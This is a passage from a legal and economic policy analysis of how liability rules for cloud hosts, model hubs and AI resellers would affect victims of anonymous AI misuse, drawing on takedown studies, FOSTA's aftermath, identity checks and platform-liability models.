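| Share that raised questions about validity | 28.4%, not counting mismatched works | 70.2%, or 36.8% without one prolific sender |

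In 4.2 percent of the Web Search requests, the targeted material clearly did not match the work the sender claimed to own. That suggests about 4.5 million such mistakes among the 108 million requests, with a margin of error from 2 million to 7 million. One prolific sender submitted nearly 53 percent of the requests in the Image Search sample, and none of hers appeared to concern copyright.

Some of the questionable requests may have been valid. About 7 percent of the Web Search requests raised a possible fair use defense, which a court might have rejected. Others identified the work poorly but may have concerned a real infringement. Google seems to have honored most of the questionable requests. TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”* reports that the company acted on 97.5 percent of all requests. At that rate, even if every request it rejected had been questionable,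 it would still have honored about nine in ten of the questionable Web Search requests.

It is less clear how far these figures apply to a model hub. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection From Small Copyright Owners!* objects that the samples cover only notices in Lumen, most of which went to Google. The criticism is fair because most of the providers that Urban and colleagues surveyed or interviewed got relatively few notices and had people read them. Google paid for part of the research but did not review the results before publication. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021) adds that many studies of over-removal are by people particularly interested in free expression, and hopes for more data from victims and copyright owners. Researchers therefore know more about lawful material that providers removed than about unlawful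 material they left up.

Congress included two safeguards in the copyright rule, counter-notices and damages against senders who knowingly lie, but neither has worked very well. Urban and colleagues found no use of counter-notices in their samples, and providers described the procedure as impractical.

The penalty for false notices has had some effect in extreme cases. In 2004 Diebold, a maker of voting machines, agreed to pay $125,000 after a court found that it had knowingly misused takedown notices against people who published its internal emails. But someone who sends a careless notice in good faith owes nothing. Urban and colleagues would require senders to swear that their claims are accurate, make it easier to win damages for bogus notices, and end the ten-day wait that the statute still imposes before material goes back up.

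California's AB 621 lacks both safeguards, but it should not attract large numbers of automated complaints, because only the person pictured or a public prosecutor can start its 30-day period.

### What followed FOSTA

The Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA) shows what can happen when Congress removes immunity for a particular harm. Since April 11, 2018, Section 230 has not protected sites from certain claims that they knowingly assisted sex trafficking. FOSTA also made it a crime to run a site with the intent to promote or facilitate someone else's prostitution, punishable by up to 25 years in prison in the worst cases.

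Some companies acted before FOSTA took effect. Craigslist closed its American personals section on March 23, two days after Congress passed the bill, saying it could not take the risk without jeopardizing its other services. *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns* (Zeng, Smith and Danaher, 2022) says that ads for commercial sex dominated the section, but people also used it to find dates. Fight for the Future (2025), a group that campaigns against the law, reports that Reddit began deleting content preemptively and Google removed adult material from Google Drive accounts. *Erased* (Blunt and Wolf, 2020) reports that VerifyHim, a tool sex workers used to screen clients, also disappeared after FOSTA passed.

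Federal authorities seized Backpage, the largest site for commercial sex advertisements, on April 6, five days before FOSTA became law. They prosecuted its operators mainly under older laws on money laundering and racketeering. FOSTA still often gets the blame for the closure, for example in Shah's *The illegal market for sex in the United States* (2026). *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, concludes that the seizure and the law came too close together to separate their effects on the market.

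Prosecutors rarely charged the new crime at first. GAO counted at least 11 federal criminal cases against people who ran such platforms from 2014 through 2020, and only one included a charge under the new provision. Justice Department officials said this was because the law was new and other statutes had worked well. By March 2021 no court had awarded damages or restitution under the provision. Gretta Goodwin, a GAO director, told Filter for *Federal Watchdog* that it might be premature to call the law useless to law enforcement. The threat of prosecution can deter people even when few are charged, but many operators moved their platforms abroad, which made it harder for the police to gather evidence.

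Zeng and colleagues tested whether closing Backpage and Craigslist's personals had reduced crime or put women in more danger. They compared 153 American cities, reasoning that any effect should be larger where people had used the sites more. They found no effect on sex trafficking cases, prostitution arrests, rapes or killings of women. Within six months, other sites had gained almost as many advertisements as the closed sites had lost, and about 75 percent of the increase went to sites outside American jurisdiction.

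The effects look much worse in surveys of sex workers. Blunt and Wolf surveyed 98 people online, about three-quarters of them in the United States, and 72.5 percent said they faced more economic instability after April 2018. Shah cites a finding that 33.8 percent reported more violence from clients. Blunt and Wolf separately surveyed 38 street-based workers and found that the changes had affected them less immediately.

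Reason's *Deplatforming Doesn't Make Sex Work Safer* describes a later survey of 440 sex workers by Melissa Ditmore and colleagues, which found that 78.2 percent had lost access to at least one online platform. Of those, 88.4 percent said their income fell as a result. Some respondents did legal work, such as performing on webcam. But neither survey is representative, and not every lost account was related to FOSTA. One of Blunt and Wolf's respondents lost her PayPal account around 2015, before FOSTA became law.

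The surveys and the city comparison can both be right. The total number of advertisements may recover while many individual workers lose clients or income. Counts of rapes and killings also include many victims who do not sell sex, so a moderate rise in violence against sex workers might not show up in them. The evidence that some people lost money and useful tools because of FOSTA is reasonably good, but the evidence that it increased serious violence is weak, as is the evidence that it reduced trafficking.

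A supporter of liability could reply that Congress should have defined the crime more narrowly. A federal appeals court in Washington did read it narrowly in 2023, ruling that "promote or facilitate" covers only aiding and abetting, but Craigslist had closed its personals five years earlier. A narrow definition helps most if companies can understand it before they decide what to remove.

AB 621 follows this advice in part, because its presumption against hosts depends on a primary-purpose test and a specific notice. Hosts also face civil penalties instead of prison. Far fewer lawful services should disappear than after FOSTA, though AB 621 has been in force for less than a year and nobody appears to have measured its effects. Minnesota's ban is a greater risk to lawful uses because it has no exception for people who consent to having their pictures altered.

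### When a host can only cut off everyone

A platform can usually delete a single post, but companies further from the user have fewer options. In Wu's example, a blogger can delete a comment, but the domain registrar can only cancel the blog's address, which in practice takes the whole site offline. In 2007 the registrar GoDaddy did this to a computer security site after MySpace complained about a list of MySpace users' passwords, and visitors temporarily lost access to the site's entire archive.

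A complainant can also look for the company least willing to resist, which Kreimer (2006) calls the problem of the weakest link. Diebold sent notices to a nonprofit internet provider because a site it hosted had linked to the emails. Diebold also complained to the company that connected the nonprofit to the internet. If that company had cut the connection, every other site the nonprofit hosted would have gone offline too.

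A cloud host may also be unable to block only the harmful uses when its customer runs an AI service for other people. Suppose a photo-editing company has 50,000 users, and 50 of them make fake nudes. The company can block those 50, but its host may see only a rented server. The host can either shut down the service for all 50,000 users or ask the company to deal with the problem. A sensible rule would let the host ask first and make it liable only if the company did nothing. Less would be lost by cutting off the nudify operator in case A, because few of its users are doing anything lawful.

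A right of appeal would help customers whom a host cuts off by mistake. Wu mentions the blogging service LiveJournal, which deleted hundreds of journals, including fiction and discussion groups, during a 2007 campaign against pedophiles. It restored many of them after users protested. The EU's Digital Services Act protects customers more dependably by requiring hosts to explain why they removed material or closed an account. Larger online platforms must also provide a free way to complain, but the act does not require an ordinary cloud host to hear an appeal. Even a successful appeal may come too late for a small business that has been offline for two weeks.

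Removing a general-purpose model from a hub affects still more people, including illustrators, researchers and anyone whose software downloads the model automatically. In 2024 the AI company Runway removed its widely used copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, and programs that fetched the file from there stopped working until users switched to another copy. Runway's decision had no known connection with liability, but a hub that removed a popular model after a legal complaint would disrupt users in the same way.

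Lawful uses would be at less risk if hubs had to remove only models built for abuse. Britain has tried this with its criminal offense for AI tools designed or adapted to make child sexual abuse images. The approach works well for a small add-on that only undresses people. It is harder to apply to models of real people, who may have consented or made the models themselves. Civitai avoided having to check for consent by banning all such models.

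### Who needs to stay anonymous?

Identity checks can harm lawful customers even if the host accepts everyone. A journalist may want to search leaked documents with an AI model without giving a cloud company a record that a government could demand. A dissident has more to fear from such a record if his own government could demand it. A woman using a chatbot to plan where to go when she leaves a violent partner may not want an account that connects her legal name with her new address. Researchers who test safeguards have a more awkward problem, because their prompts can look exactly like an abuser's, as they did in the AI Forensics tests.

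There seems to be no good estimate of how many people use AI services anonymously for reasons like these. The risks of collecting identity documents are clearer. Tea is an app where women warn one another about men they have dated. To keep the service safe, it used to ask new users for a selfie or identity document to prove that they were women. In July 2025 hackers obtained about 72,000 images from the app, including roughly 13,000 selfies and identity photographs of women who might have reason to fear exposure.

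From 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify users' identities before letting them post. The Constitutional Court struck down the rule in 2012, finding little evidence that it had reduced illegal posts and noting that some users had moved to foreign sites. AI customers could likewise switch to foreign providers, or run an open-weight model at home. Running one at home needs a fairly powerful computer, so identity checks on rented servers would mostly affect people who cannot afford one.

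The best answer to these concerns is for a third party to keep the customer's name and disclose it only under a court order. The host would know that the account belonged to a real person, and a victim with a good claim could still find that person. American courts have already developed part of this system. In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), which Wu cites, a local politician wanted to identify an anonymous critic through internet records. Delaware's Supreme Court refused because the politician had not shown a strong enough defamation claim.

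The other part, an independent company that holds the name, is less proven for AI services. Documents can also still be exposed after they move to another company. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that a breach involving an outside customer-service company might have exposed ID photographs of about 70,000 users. The arrangement protects the dissident even less, because his own government may control the courts. Storing the name in a country with stronger protections would help him but also make the name harder for victims to obtain.

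### Would the largest companies benefit?

Much of the cost of complying with liability rules is fixed. Suppose a host needs a legal and security team that costs $500,000 a year. With 10,000 customers, the team costs $50 per customer, a quarter of the $200 the invented host earned from each. With 10 million customers, it costs five cents per customer. Smaller providers interviewed by Urban and colleagues feared that the filters and automated systems used by the largest companies would become the expected standard, and thought the cost could keep new firms out. They also said that the high damages available for copyright infringement could easily put a company out of business.

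Goemans and colleagues raise the same concern about licensing or entry requirements for AI companies, which they say could favor established firms and reduce competition. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, so the harm they acknowledge would fall largely on their employer's competitors. Nobody seems to have measured how secondary liability affects competition among AI hosts.

Events after the Backpage seizure complicate the prediction. Zeng and colleagues found that the market for commercial sex advertisements became less concentrated once its two biggest sites were gone. Large American companies with a lot to lose left the risky business, and smaller sites abroad replaced them. Liability for AI might both help the largest hosts win ordinary customers and send customers with legal but controversial projects to obscure hosts that victims cannot easily sue.

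Nonprofit hubs and universities may earn nothing from a model they offer for free, so even a small legal risk can outweigh the benefit to them. Open-weight developers cannot recall a model after release, so they can do little to limit their liability from then on. Broad liability for later misuse would therefore give developers a reason to keep models closed, even when most people would use them lawfully.

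Exemptions can reduce these burdens. The EU, for example, already has exemptions for small marketplaces and noncommercial free software. Exempting small cloud hosts would be riskier, because a nudify service needs only a few rented chips and its operator would have a strong incentive to rent them from an exempt host.

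## What would each liability rule change for hosts, hubs and resellers?

A lawmaker who wants infrastructure providers to do more about anonymous wrongdoers can choose from five broad rules, ranging from full immunity to liability for everything a customer does. The table assumes that each rule applies to every kind of harm, although AB 621, for example, covers only sexual deepfakes. It also assumes that Section 230 blocks claims only under full immunity.

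| Rule | What the victim must prove about the provider | What the provider would do in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Full immunity | Nothing would be enough | Only what its reputation and its other customers demand |
| Intent, as in *Cox* | It encouraged the wrong, or sold a service with no significant lawful use | Watch its advertising and drop features built for abuse |
| Notice, as in AB 621 | It received good evidence and kept serving the customer past a deadline | Staff a complaints desk, but not look for abuse |
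| Reasonable care, or a safe harbor for providers that verify customers and keep records | It skipped a precaution that a careful company would take, or broke a condition of the safe harbor | Check identities, keep logs and document both |
| Vicarious liability for all harm by customers | One of its customers did the harm | Check, monitor, raise prices, demand deposits and refuse risky customers |

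The last rule is harsher than existing vicarious liability, which also depends on the provider's control over the wrongdoer. Under all five rules, the victim can still sue the direct wrongdoer and must still prove the underlying wrong. Courts can order even a provider that is immune from damages to disclose a customer's name.

### The three cases under each rule

The next table shows what happens to the anonymous user. The provider is the cloud host in case A, the reseller in case B and the model hub in case C.

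| Rule | A: nudify operator on rented servers | B: fraudster using a reseller | C: man running a model at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full immunity | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| Intent | Untouched, unless the host courted such customers | Untouched | Untouched |
| Notice | Cut off, then probably displaced | Cut off only if someone traces the messages to his account | Untouched |
| Reasonable care | Identified if his documents are real. Otherwise displaced, or accepted under a false name | Often stopped or identified, though he can switch to an open-weight model | Untouched if he already has the file |
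| Vicarious liability | Probably displaced to a host abroad. The victim can collect from the first host | Displaced. The victim can collect if the reseller has money | Untouched if he already has the file, even if the hub closes |

Immunity and the intent rule give nearly the same results because none of these providers wants the harm. The intent rule would hold liable a host that advertises that it ignores complaints, but such a host may be as hard to find as its customers.

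A notice rule gets the operator in case A off his server, though perhaps not for long. Suppose that after each move a victim needs 14 days to find and notify the new host, the host takes the full 30 days that AB 621 allows, and the operator needs one day to reopen elsewhere. His service would be online for 44 of every 45 days. With a two-day deadline, it would still be online for 16 of every 17 days. If the victim also needed only one day to find and notify the host, it would be online for three of every four days. Lawmakers who want a notice rule to work should therefore pay as much attention to how victims find the host as to the deadline. For example, they could require content delivery networks to name the host on request.

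The notice rule is weaker in case B because a scam message does not show which company's model wrote it. The victim may not even know that AI was involved. A bank could send the text to the main developers and ask them to search their logs, but this would work only if the logs still existed and the fraudster had not rewritten the message.

Under a duty of reasonable care, a court decides after the harm what a careful host would have done. A safe harbor settles this in advance by protecting any host that meets listed conditions. The host then knows what it has to spend and has less reason to turn away lawful customers. But if the conditions covered only identity checks and records, a host could accept a customer's convincing fake passport, ignore complaints about the customer's site, and still avoid liability. A safe harbor should also require hosts to act on good evidence of harmful use.

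If the host in case A meets the conditions, it gives the victim a name instead of paying her compensation, so she gets nothing if the name is false.

Besides checking a passport, the reseller in case B could limit how many messages a new account can request and question a customer who writes as four different banks in one afternoon. A patient fraudster who imitates one bank would probably still get through.

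### What full liability adds

Only vicarious liability compensates victims when the provider was careful. It also gives the provider the strongest reason to look for harmful customers, as Hua and Spier (2024) show in *Holding Platforms Liable* with a model of a platform that serves both safe firms and a share λ of harmful ones. Each firm pays the platform a price p per interaction, and a harmful firm causes harm with probability θ, for which the platform pays damages w. The platform can spend money on audits that catch and block a harmful firm with probability e. Raising e slightly is worth λ(θw − p) per unit of e, because blocking a harmful firm saves the expected damages but loses its payment. Without liability, w is zero, so an audit only loses the platform money.

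The invented cloud host from earlier had 10,000 customers, ten of them harmful, and each harmful customer did $500,000 of damage and paid $200. If the host had to pay for all the damage, catching another 1% of the harmful customers would be worth about $5 per customer, averaged over all 10,000 (0.01 × 0.001 × $499,800). With immunity, the host would instead lose a fraction of a cent per customer in fees.

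Hua and Spier agree with the older economic work that liability is useful when wrongdoers are judgment-proof, but they find that the best level of liability may be lower than the uncompensated harm, because a fully liable platform may audit too much. In their basic model, the platform audits too much because it ignores what harmful firms gain from their business. That is a poor reason to reduce liability in case A, since few people would count a nudify operator's profits as a benefit to society, and the risk of rejecting lawful customers is a much better one.

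Higher prices would deter harmful firms only if those firms valued the service less than safe firms do. Hamdani (2003) warns in *Gatekeeper Liability* that a price increase may drive out only law-abiding clients. Most of the benefit in case A would therefore have to come from checks.

Strict liability and reasonable care also affect growth differently. Hua and Spier (2023), in *Platform Liability Rules*, consider platforms where more users increase both revenue and harm. A host that has taken reasonable care owes nothing for the remaining harm, so it has little reason to consider the harm that growth adds. A strictly liable host pays for that harm, but is also more likely to turn away lawful customers. *Contributory Copyright Infringement* similarly objects that liability without regard to knowledge would discourage investment in useful AI.

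Another problem with existing vicarious liability is that it depends on control. According to the law firm Akerman, usage logs, filters and the right to suspend users may help show that an AI company has control, while broad licensing for offline use may weaken that argument. A company that supervises its users would then face more liability than one that only publishes its weights. A safe harbor for reasonable supervision would at least remove that extra liability.

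### Where provider liability stops working

In case C, none of the five rules affects a man who already has the model. Suppose a million people download a general-purpose image model from a hub, and 100 of them each use it to do $50,000 of harm. Full liability would cost the hub $5 million, or $5 per download. A free hub would have to start charging or delete the model, but the man would still have his copy.

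His victim might not be able to use the rule anyway. The man may have no account with the hub, so it is unclear whether he is a customer. Several sites often offer identical copies of the same file, so she could not prove which hub supplied his unless his computer kept a record of the download.

A careful hub can still refuse to host add-ons built to undress people in images. That supports rules on what the hub publishes, but it does little to justify holding it liable for whatever people later do with a general-purpose model.

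### Why different providers need different rules

A reseller sells each use of a model, so it can log a request, link it to a user and refuse the next one. This makes reasonable care a practical standard for resellers. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict models while people use them, and found that major providers already have the underlying technology for 15 in commercial use, though not all of these would necessarily work against a user determined to evade them.

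A model hub controls the copies it hosts but not how people run them after downloading, so its duties should mostly concern what it knows when it publishes a file, including the file's description. It should also respond to notices about models built for abuse. If a hub runs models on its own machines, there is no obvious reason to treat those runs more leniently than a reseller's.

A cloud host can switch off a machine but often cannot read what is running on it. A notice rule suits the host because a complaint supplies the information it lacks. Identity checks could be added for customers who rent AI chips, but the host would struggle to meet a general duty to monitor.

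*Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?* (Zennyo, 2023) offers some support for matching liability to the ability to screen. In its economic model of online marketplaces, mandatory platform liability is less likely to benefit consumers when sellers are judgment-proof. But if the platform can invest in screening out such sellers, liability encourages it to do so and the gains are larger. The model also suggests that rules aimed only at established platforms may deter new platforms from entering, even though the rules exempt them.

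Separate rules can leave gaps. *Multiple Gatekeepers*, an article about securities fraud, criticizes earlier research for assuming that a single gatekeeper works on each transaction, when in practice several depend on one another. In case B, the developer may assume that the reseller checks its users, while the reseller assumes that the developer blocks dangerous requests. The law should specify what each must do.

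A liability rule should also prevent a developer from avoiding liability by selling only through resellers that have no money. One solution is to make the developer liable if it supplies a reseller that lacks insurance or keeps no user records. Sharing the work of checking identities between providers and resellers can also help. The US Commerce Department's 2024 proposal for identity checks would have let resellers of cloud services use the original provider's identification program, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

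### Could the company have built it more safely?

Peter Menell and David Nimmer, two copyright scholars, proposed in 2007 that courts judge indirect copyright liability by reasonable alternative design, a test from product liability law. A court would ask whether a safer design was feasible when the company made the product, and whether it would have reduced harm by more than it reduced the product's usefulness. They thought Sony would still have won the Betamax case, because the alternatives would have hurt legitimate users and done little for copyright owners.

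A version for generative AI would cover the company's conduct as well as its software. A court could consider whether the developer filtered requests and outputs, tried to break its own safeguards before release, and closed repeat offenders' accounts. The standard would rise as technology improved. Congress could also give companies that met it some protection from vicarious liability, so that they would not be penalized for staying in touch with their users.

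This approach works best against the reseller and the developer in case B. The victim could point to a specific precaution, such as giving each user a code that the developer can block, and the court could weigh its cost. The victim in case A could also criticize the developer of the image model, but she would have to show that the safer version would have prevented her picture. That is difficult if an older, less restricted model was already available.

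For a cloud host, the obvious alternative to a private server is one the host can inspect. Inspection would make the service much less useful to hospitals, law firms and many other lawful customers, so the host should usually win. A hub would have more trouble defending its decision to publish an add-on that only undresses people. The test adds little in case C if the man used a general-purpose model and no safer version would have been nearly as useful.

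The test might also slightly discourage companies from inventing safeguards that courts could later require of them, but companies have other reasons to want safeguards, including protecting their reputations. For copyright, *Cox* is the larger obstacle, because it makes courts unlikely to adopt the test without help from Congress. State courts already use similar reasoning in product liability cases, so victims of fake nudes may not need a new law to make the argument.

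### When the customer promises to pay

AI companies already try to pass liability to their customers by contract. In a warranty, the user promises that something is true or will remain so, for example that they will not infringe copyright. In an indemnity, the user promises to cover the company's losses. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) examined the terms of 86 generative AI tools and found that 72 included user warranties, and half of those included a promise not to infringe. Indemnities were even more common.

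| What can require the user to pay the company | Share of the 75 tools with an indemnity |
|---|---|
| Breaking the terms | 85.3% |
| Using the service | 80% |
| The user's content | 74.7% |
| AI-generated output | 13.3% |

These clauses could ruin an honest user whose name and address the company knows. Newman and Sawicki worry about people who infringe by accident because they cannot predict a model's output. They recommend that lawmakers void some one-sided terms and consider penalizing companies that overuse them.

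An indemnity is worth little against the fraudster in case B, who may be untraceable or penniless, so courts should not treat it as a precaution. Terms that ban abuse are more useful because they give the reseller a clear contractual reason to close the fraudster's account.

Indemnities can work better between companies. A developer usually knows who its resellers are, so it can make them promise to pay for harm caused by poor identity checks. If a reseller is too small to keep that promise, the developer can require it to carry insurance.

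### Insurance and bonds for unverified customers

Akerman suggests that AI companies consider liability insurance. A policy helps the victim if it covers damages the reseller can't pay, and the insurer may also offer the reseller a lower premium for better controls. Insurance has much less influence on the fraudster, who doesn't pay the premium.

A host could instead require customers who refuse to identify themselves to buy insurance that pays their victims. Suppose 1,000 of the invented host's 10,000 customers choose to stay anonymous, including all ten harmful ones. The insurer must collect $5,000 from each to cover the $5 million of harm. Each lawful customer values the service at exactly $5,000, so any administrative fee would make them leave. The premium would then rise for those who remained, until only the harmful customers had a reason to stay. Insurance could protect anonymity only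 if the insurer had another way to distinguish lawful customers from harmful ones.

With a surety bond, a company called a surety pays the victim and then tries to recover the money from the customer. The surety would want to know who the customer is, so a bond would protect the customer's anonymity no better than giving their name to any other third party.

Another option is to make the provider itself act as an insurer but cap what it owes. John Coffee, a law professor, proposed this for gatekeepers in corporate fraud, with the cap set at a multiple of the highest annual revenue they had recently received from the client. An accounting firm may earn millions from one client, but the invented host earns $200. Even with a cap of ten times that revenue, it would owe only $2,000 for $500,000 of harm. A cap high enough to matter to the victim would be out of proportion to what most hosts earn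 from a customer.

### Regulation and criminal enforcement instead

Legislatures can also require developers to build particular safeguards. California's SB 243, for example, requires companies that operate companion chatbots to have procedures for users in crisis. A regulator can enforce such a duty without finding an anonymous wrongdoer or proving what he intended. The EU's nudification ban works in much the same way for developers. But as Ansari notes, further training can remove the safeguards inside an open-weight model.

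The White House favors federal rules over state liability. Its March 2026 framework would stop states from holding developers liable for third parties' unlawful use of their models, but would let states enforce fraud, consumer protection and child safety laws, according to Tran's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* (2026). Tran points out that a design duty can be hard to separate from liability for a user's conduct. A law that requires a filter clearly imposes a design duty, but if it also penalizes the developer whenever a user gets around the filter, the developer could argue that it is being penalized for someone else's wrong. The framework's recommendation refers to developers, so its effect on a law about hosts, such as AB 621, would depend on what Congress wrote.

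Congress has several draft AI bills, but they mostly concern developers, so they may do little about a cloud host that ignores complaints. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan proposal that would make large developers address catastrophic risks and impose a three-year bar on state laws aimed at model development. In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports on a House Democrat's draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that Democrats, who will control both chambers from January, are preparing bills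 that cover company liability.

Regulating hosts directly would fill that gap. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) includes know-your-customer checks in a wider plan for the industry and provides sample legislation. In a paper on hostile AI operations that fall short of armed force, Luo (2026) argues that liability after the harm is not enough. Luo lists customer identification, record preservation, reports of defined high-risk activity and targeted suspensions as possible measures. A regulator could fine a host for failing to keep records before any customer caused harm, but the victim in case A would still need her own claim to get compensation.

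A narrower House bill introduced by Gottheimer (2026) would require cloud companies to find out whether specified foreign entities are using American data centers to train AI models. It would not cover a nudify operator who only runs a finished model. Broader checks could cost American companies business. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) predicted that law-abiding foreign customers might move to providers outside the United States to avoid the proposed reporting rules.

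The law could also require hosts to report suspicious customers, as banks do. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* discusses a similar proposal, under which lawyers and other corporate gatekeepers would have to report suspicions to regulators but would not have to stop the client. Existing liability would remain in place. Reports could help the police find the operator in case A, but a host that fears punishment for not reporting will report too much. If it reported every account that the invented scanner flagged, more than nine in ten reports would be about lawful customers.

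A licensing system would give regulators more power, since they could stop a host from operating at all. That might be reasonable for a few companies with very large computing clusters, but it would be excessive for every business that rents out a server. The nudify operator could also still use a foreign host.

Criminal enforcement targets the person who did the harm and burdens lawful customers very little. But investigators have to find him first, and he may live in a country that will not arrest or extradite him. Investigators will often need the provider's account and payment records, so some record-keeping duties would help even if providers owed no damages. The man in case C may be the easiest to prosecute, because he posted the pictures himself.
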